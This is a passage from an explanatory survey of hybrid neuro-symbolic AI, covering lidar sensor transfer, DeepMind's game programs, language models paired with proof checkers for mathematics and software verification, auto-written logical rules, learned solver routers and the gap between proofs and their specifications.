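A network trained on data from one lidar sensor can do poorly on data from another, partly because the sensors space their beams differently. On a common 64-beam sensor, neighbouring beams are about 0.4 degrees apart, which is about 30 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres, so about five of them hit a car 1.5 metres high. On a common 32-beam sensor, the spacing is about 1.3 degrees, or 93 centimetres at the same distance, and only one or two beams hit the car. A network that learned to recognise cars at that distance from five rows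 of points has not been trained to recognise them from one or two.

The other reason is size. Many detectors start from a template and adjust it to the points. For KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, the usual car template is 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.56 high. For the American data of the self-driving company Waymo, it is 4.7 by 2.1 by 1.7. Tests usually count a detection as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least 70 per cent, measured as their shared volume divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose a detector finds an American car's centre and direction exactly but draws a box of the German size. The smaller box lies inside the larger, so the overlap is

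(3.9 × 1.6 × 1.56) ÷ (4.7 × 2.1 × 1.7) = 9.7 ÷ 16.8 = 0.58

and the detection counts as a miss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, found that differences in car size were the main obstacle when they moved detectors between the two countries.

Engineers can correct much of this without labelling any new scans. *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) moved a detector from Waymo's data to KITTI. Unchanged, the detector scored 27.5 out of 100 on three-dimensional boxes but 67.6 on the boxes' outlines on the ground alone, so it was finding most cars and getting their boxes wrong. Rescaling the cars in its training data to the average German size raised the three-dimensional score to 59.2. Retraining the detector as well on its own confident labels for the new scans raised the score to 73.4, practically the same as a detector trained on KITTI's labels (73.5).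 These figures are for cars, which are plentiful and similar in shape.

In a hybrid system, the rules applied to the detector's output also depend on assumptions about the sensor. A rule that treats any point 1.7 metres below the lidar as road surface works only if the lidar is mounted 1.7 metres above the road. A rule that ignores objects with fewer than five points removes distant cars when the sensor has fewer beams. Neither rule produces an error message when it fails.

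The reasoning component can be reused even when the kind of data changes. *What's Left?* (Hsu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) presents LEFT, which answers questions about pictures, three-dimensional scenes and recordings of human movement, and also guides a robot arm. A language model turns the question into a logical formula, and one program, the executor, evaluates formulas for all four kinds of data. Only the small networks that decide whether a concept applies are specific to each kind.

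Take the request to find the chair to the left of the table. The executor needs a score for "chair" and a score for "left of the table" for every object. It takes the lower of the two as the score for both being true, and then picks the object with the highest result:

| Object | "Chair" | "Left of the table" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The network for "left" can compare horizontal positions in a photograph, but in a three-dimensional scene left depends on where the viewer stands, so another network has to learn it from other measurements. The formula and the arithmetic that combines the scores stay the same.

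Because the executor is differentiable, meaning that training can pass corrections back through it, the concept networks can learn from questions and answers alone. This makes it practical to move the system to a new kind of data, but every new set of networks can also learn reasoning shortcuts. Even if the networks for photographs learned the correct meaning of "left", the networks for scans may not.

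### Which layers carry over

In the table, "reusable" means a layer usually works unchanged, "refit" means it keeps its form but needs new training data, settings or wording, and "rebuilt" means somebody has to make it again. A system that depends on a special property of its subject, as the geometry provers depend on diagrams with coordinates, will need more rebuilding.

| Layer | Longer problems of the same kind | New domain | New kind of data |
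|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, prover or inference engine | Reusable, but the search may need guidance | Reusable if its language can express the new problems | Reusable |
| Rules and formal vocabulary | Reusable | Rebuilt | Reusable if the concepts stay the same |
| Language model that translates or proposes | Reusable, with more chances of error per problem | Refit | Reusable for questions in words |
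| Perception network | Reusable | Refit | Rebuilt (refit for a new sensor of the same type) |
| Assumptions about size and geometry | Reusable | Refit | Rebuilt |
| Confidence scores and thresholds | Refit | Refit | Refit |
| Control code | Refit: limits on steps and retries | Refit: prompts, checks and advice text | Refit: handling of the input |
| Test questions and answer key | Refit: add longer problems | Rebuilt | Rebuilt |

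## Whether general models remove the need for a special assembly

Most of the work of moving a hybrid system to a new domain goes into rules, formal vocabulary and test questions. A general model that did well in every domain without them would make this work unnecessary. Researchers disagreed about this long before language models could write proofs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, hold the two best-known positions.

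### Marcus and Sutton

Marcus argues that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols, above all variables that can stand for anything. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. Given 1111, a person who has understood the task writes 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110. The rule "output = x" avoids this error because x can be any number. Marcus wants to combine such rules with neural networks, and he and Belle make the same case for today's systems in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

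Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes a pattern in the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method with less built-in knowledge and far more computation overtakes the program. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

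The positions partly overlap. Tree search fits Sutton's advice and is also a symbolic program. An exact proof checker contains the rules of logic but no guidance on how to find a proof. The dispute is mainly about whether to build in knowledge of particular subjects, such as a list of useful constructions in geometry, and whether a large network can learn rules as dependable as hand-written ones.

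### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs allow a fairly clean test, because the company removed hand-made knowledge in steps. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human players from about 30 million positions in their games. Its networks also received hand-made features, such as whether a stone could escape a ladder, a standard capturing sequence. AlphaGo Zero (2017) received only the positions of the stones and learned entirely by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

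Later the same year, AlphaZero dropped further assumptions about Go. One was that a rotated board is equivalent to the original, which is false in chess. The same method learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. MuZero (2019) searched without access to the rules. One network turns the position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how those numbers change after a possible move and what reward follows, and a third estimates which moves are promising and who will win. The program uses these predictions to search ahead.

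| Program | Learned from human games | Hand-made features | Exact rules inside the search | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | No | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

All four programs kept the tree search, which greatly improved their play. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale with its search and 3,055 without it. The network alone was therefore slightly weaker than the first published AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144. Marcus objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that this search was built in rather than learned. MuZero's training also still relied on exact rules, because an ordinary program outside MuZero decided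 which moves were legal and who had won.

The games therefore support Sutton's case against building in knowledge of the subject and Marcus's case for keeping an exact symbolic part. But games suit learning unusually well. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, each with a definite winner, and contract review has no comparable supply of cases with clear outcomes. The evidence from olympiad geometry is more mixed. HAGeo's hand-written heuristics beat AlphaGeometry's trained model, but general language models have reached gold-medal level with proofs in prose.

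### General models with a proof checker

AlphaGeometry needed its own language, its own deduction engine and a model trained on 100 million synthetic theorems. In 2026 a general model and a general proof checker solved a much harder problem without any of these. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long and that six checkers accept it.

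Claude had human help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, have real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement correctly expresses this claim.

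That check is easy to neglect when machines produce many results. According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that accompanied OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem their paper claimed, although the checker had accepted them all. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof concerned a related gap between a checked theorem and the prose argument for it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems to produce a complete Lean version of the existing human proof. Mathematicians had begun a community project with the same aim in 2024.

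### Proofs about ordinary software

The same combination now works on programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

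Two news reports, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explain the procedure:

1. The compiler turns a library and its fuzz test into machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors.
2. An automatic step turns the fuzz test into a theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
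3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean.
4. Rocq's kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid, checks it.

The theorem covers every input up to the size limit, while a fuzz test can only sample them. The proofs total about 180 million lines. OpenNET gives a typical length of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody could review that much text by hand, so the value of the proofs depends on the kernel and the theorem's wording.

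The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote repairs. If a library needed repair, the proof can hold only for the repaired code, so users of older copies don't benefit until they update.

The project could cover so many libraries partly because "does not crash" means the same thing for every program and developers had already written the fuzz tests, so nobody had to work out what each library should do. The guarantee is correspondingly narrow. According to EconoTimes, it assumes one thread, a fixed memory budget, and a model of Linux and of the processor, and it applies to 239 specified entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. It does not rule out other bugs, so a library that returned the wrong answer without crashing would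 pass.

Proving that a program gives the right answer requires a description of that answer. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to its published standard, which served as the description. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn a cryptographic standard into a formal specification, a tool called Aeneas turns the Rust program into a model in Lean, and AI agents help prove that the two match. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes the same division of labour, with language models used only for the proofs. These are still hybrid systems, but people no longer have to write the proofs, which used to be the most laborious part.

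The formal parts must also be adapted when the hardware changes. Most laptops and servers run x86 or ARM processors, whose machine code differs from RISC-V, so these proofs do not apply to programs on those machines. A separate team has begun work on x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls x86 notably harder to model and describes a framework that combines frontier models with expert human guidance.

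A proof about one component leaves the others unchecked. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a fuzz test of a version of zlib with a Lean proof of correctness. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code. The proof was right about everything it covered, but the test found two bugs elsewhere, one of them a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

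### Aristotle, from olympiad problems to chips

Harmonic's Aristotle system began with mathematics and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Harmonic's 2025 description, it combined a search for Lean proofs, a language model that suggested intermediate steps in prose, and a separate solver for plane geometry, rather than using a single general model.

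In October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to the programming language C and the chip-design language Verilog. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) explains that Aristotle reads the code, suggests properties to test, and then lists which ones it proved, which it could not prove, and what each result assumes. Listing the assumptions is useful because it shows readers the limits of the guarantee.

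Researchers at General Atomics tried Aristotle at the DIII-D fusion facility in San Diego, where it found several rare errors in Verilog code already running in an instrument. In a second exercise, they gave it a research paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours, Aristotle wrote a C program for the paper's calculation, wrote a Verilog version and proved that the two agree bit for bit. The proof shows that the translation from C to Verilog is exact, but not that the C program follows the paper, because Aristotle wrote that program from prose. These results come from a conference abstract by Aristotle's users, which does not compare it with other tools.

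### General models as the perception layer

Coding agents can already search for better harnesses, and general models can take over other layers too. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, tested general models in place of a concept network. Their baseline, Scallop, trains a network through a symbolic program, much as DeepProbLog does. For the alternative, they asked a large general model for the concepts and passed its answer to the same kind of program, with no training.

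The largest general models beat Scallop on questions about family relations in a text and about pictures of simple objects. Scallop stayed ahead at adding five handwritten digits and at naming plants from photographs of leaves, though its lead shrank as the general models grew.

Part of Scallop's lead on leaves looks like a reasoning shortcut. Stein and colleagues hired ten people to judge cases where Scallop named the plant correctly and the general model did not. The judges rejected Scallop's description of the leaf's edge in 59 per cent of cases and of its shape in 60 per cent, although they often disagreed with one another. Scallop also lost its lead on digits when the researchers added visual noise, a distribution shift that the general model handled better.

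Gemini 2.0 Flash still answered more questions correctly when it only extracted the facts and left the reasoning to a program than when it reasoned in prose, and its accuracy fell less on long chains of relations. That model is old, and newer ones solve many such problems in prose, as Gemma 4 did in Sarkar's experiment.

### Models that write the rules

A general model can also write the rules. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, studied a kind of network whose last layer enforces a formula. In their example, a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Suppose the network gives "green" a probability of 0.9, "clear" 0.8 and "forward" 0.7, and treats them as independent. The forbidden combination, green and clear but not forward, has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. The layer sets this to 0 and divides the probabilities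 of the other combinations by their total, 0.784, so that they add up to 1. The probability that all three hold rises from 0.504 to 0.643.

Experts usually write these formulas. Bortolotti and colleagues instead gave language models a description of each task, along with the name and meaning of every variable, and had them write the formula as Python code. They compared the results with expert formulas on 18 tasks, including sudoku, driving and handwritten arithmetic.

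| Model | Tasks with a usable formula | Tasks with an exactly correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18 | 16 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 10 |

The smaller models mostly failed in visible ways, producing no formula, a formula that nothing could satisfy, or one that crashed the next step. Wrong formulas that run are rarer, and some do more harm than others. If a model omits the word "clear" and writes "if the light is green, the car moves forward", the system can never report a car that waits at a green light because the road is blocked. A formula that is too loose does less harm because it still allows the right answer, and training can teach the network to avoid the wrong answers.

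Some of the models' formulas were too loose and others were too strict. On a path-finding task, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a formula that allowed 1.75 times as many answers as the correct one. The system's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed and false detections, fell by only 0.03. On a puzzle with coloured shapes, Qwen's formula allowed 2 per cent of the valid answers, and the score fell by 0.11. It fell by about 0.05 with the correct formulas from the other two models.

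Even correct formulas lowered the score by up to 0.09 on some tasks, so a small drop in accuracy does not show that a formula is wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues expect training to compensate for loose formulas only on data that resembles the training data. After a distribution shift, the formulas alone would have to exclude wrong answers.

People still contributed a lot to these results by choosing the variables and writing the descriptions. Averaged over models and formats, detailed descriptions raised the F1 score of the formulas from 0.33 to 0.46. On a harder set of combinatorial problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.32. All the models had open weights, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better. Even a correct rule does not prevent a reasoning shortcut in the network that supplies its concepts.

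### Routers learned from examples

The choice between a solver and a language model can also come from data. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, built a router for a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. The router sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to three exact solvers and sends word problems to Phi-4-mini, a small language model.

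The router replaces each word or symbol with one of 12 types, so that "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. For each category, an algorithm called L* then learns a simple machine that accepts or rejects sequences of types. It asks Phi-4-mini whether examples belong to the category and tests candidate machines on 40 labelled questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 new questions. The limits in tokens (pieces of words) apply to the language model's answers to word problems.

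| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router, 512 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Learned router, 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Phi-4-mini writes a Python program | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| Phi-4-mini chooses among the same solvers | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |

A hand-written router scored 99.0 per cent with 512 tokens, so using a learned router instead lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the model that chose its own solver is fairest at 30 tokens, where the router leads by 19 points. Phi-4-mini often failed to call the logic engine or called the algebra solver in the wrong format.

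The routing was easy because logic questions and word problems each came from their own dataset, and arithmetic and algebra came from separate parts of a third. A simple classifier based on word types also sorted every question correctly. L* did equally well without Phi-4-mini's answers. People still wrote the 12 types, the solvers and the order of priority. In a real stream of questions, some would fit two categories or none.

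A large language model can choose the solver without any such training. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B picked among three logic tools and chose the intended one for 86.0 per cent of 500 questions. It did so every time on two datasets, 92 per cent of the time on ProofWriter and 85 per cent on FOLIO, which implies only about 53 per cent on the fifth, ProntoQA. The score counts only the choice of tool, and an unintended tool may still solve the question. On FOLIO and ProofWriter the model relied on the words "true, false, or uncertain" in the question, which users would seldom include.

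### Who decides what to prove

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream, because a proof checker rejects a model's invalid proofs and forces it to retry. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks this has happened, but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

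*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two ways a valid proof can miss its purpose. One is that the formal model may differ from the program. A team asked Claude for a specification of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, and got back essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses. The specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on agreement with the real program.

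The theorem may also differ from the intended statement. In one example, a model translated the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in specifications being difficult. But their examples are consistent with the faithfulness results for autoformalisation, and some of the choices they list do not depend on a model's skill. For instance, before verifying a queue that several programs share, somebody has to decide whether it must preserve the order of its items and whether it may run out of memory. A better model could propose sensible answers, but the owner of the software would still have to approve them.

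### Small models and loops that may not end

Hand-written parts remain useful when the model has to be small or use little compute. Phi-4-mini alone got 37.3 per cent of the Raspberry Pi questions right, and adding the hand-written router and solvers raised this to 79.7 per cent with the same limit of 30 tokens. Each solver answered in 11 milliseconds or less, while a word problem with 512 tokens took more than two minutes. The benefit shrinks with stronger models. In VerIbmc, for example, the symbolic candidates no longer helped the largest model.

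Bigger models also do not remove a weakness in the usual guess-and-check loop. Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, points out that a language model may ignore the checker's feedback and keep repeating a mistake, so the loop can run forever even when the number of possible answers is finite. A conventional solver avoids this by ruling out answers that have already failed.

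Bembenek proposes Neurosymbolic Transition Systems, in which the developer writes an ordinary search algorithm and the language model only influences its choices. For example, a search for a program that meets a specification can build candidates from variables, constants and operations. The language model predicts the finished program and the steps that lead to it, and the search tries those steps first. If a step fails, the failure is fed back to the model, which revises its prediction.

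Meanwhile, the search keeps trying every other possibility in turn, so bad guesses slow it down but cannot block a solution forever. The syllogism prover that falls back on all its premises has the same protection. The proposal has had little testing. In a proof of concept, ChatGPT found valid derivations for one set of logical rules, but Bembenek did not compare a complete system with ordinary loops. Even if the search is guaranteed to succeed eventually, it may be too slow to use.

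### Tasks without an exact check

Exact checkers help only where somebody can state what counts as correct. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. A checker filters out a model's bad attempts in use and can supply a dependable reward in training, but advice on a contract dispute has no such checker.

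Even in mathematics, a proof checker can establish that a solution is right, but not that it is new. Of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown.

If a shop's website lets a customer claim the same refund twice, it doesn't crash, so a fuzz test won't detect the problem. Programmers call this a logic bug, because the program breaks a rule that its developers took for granted. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.
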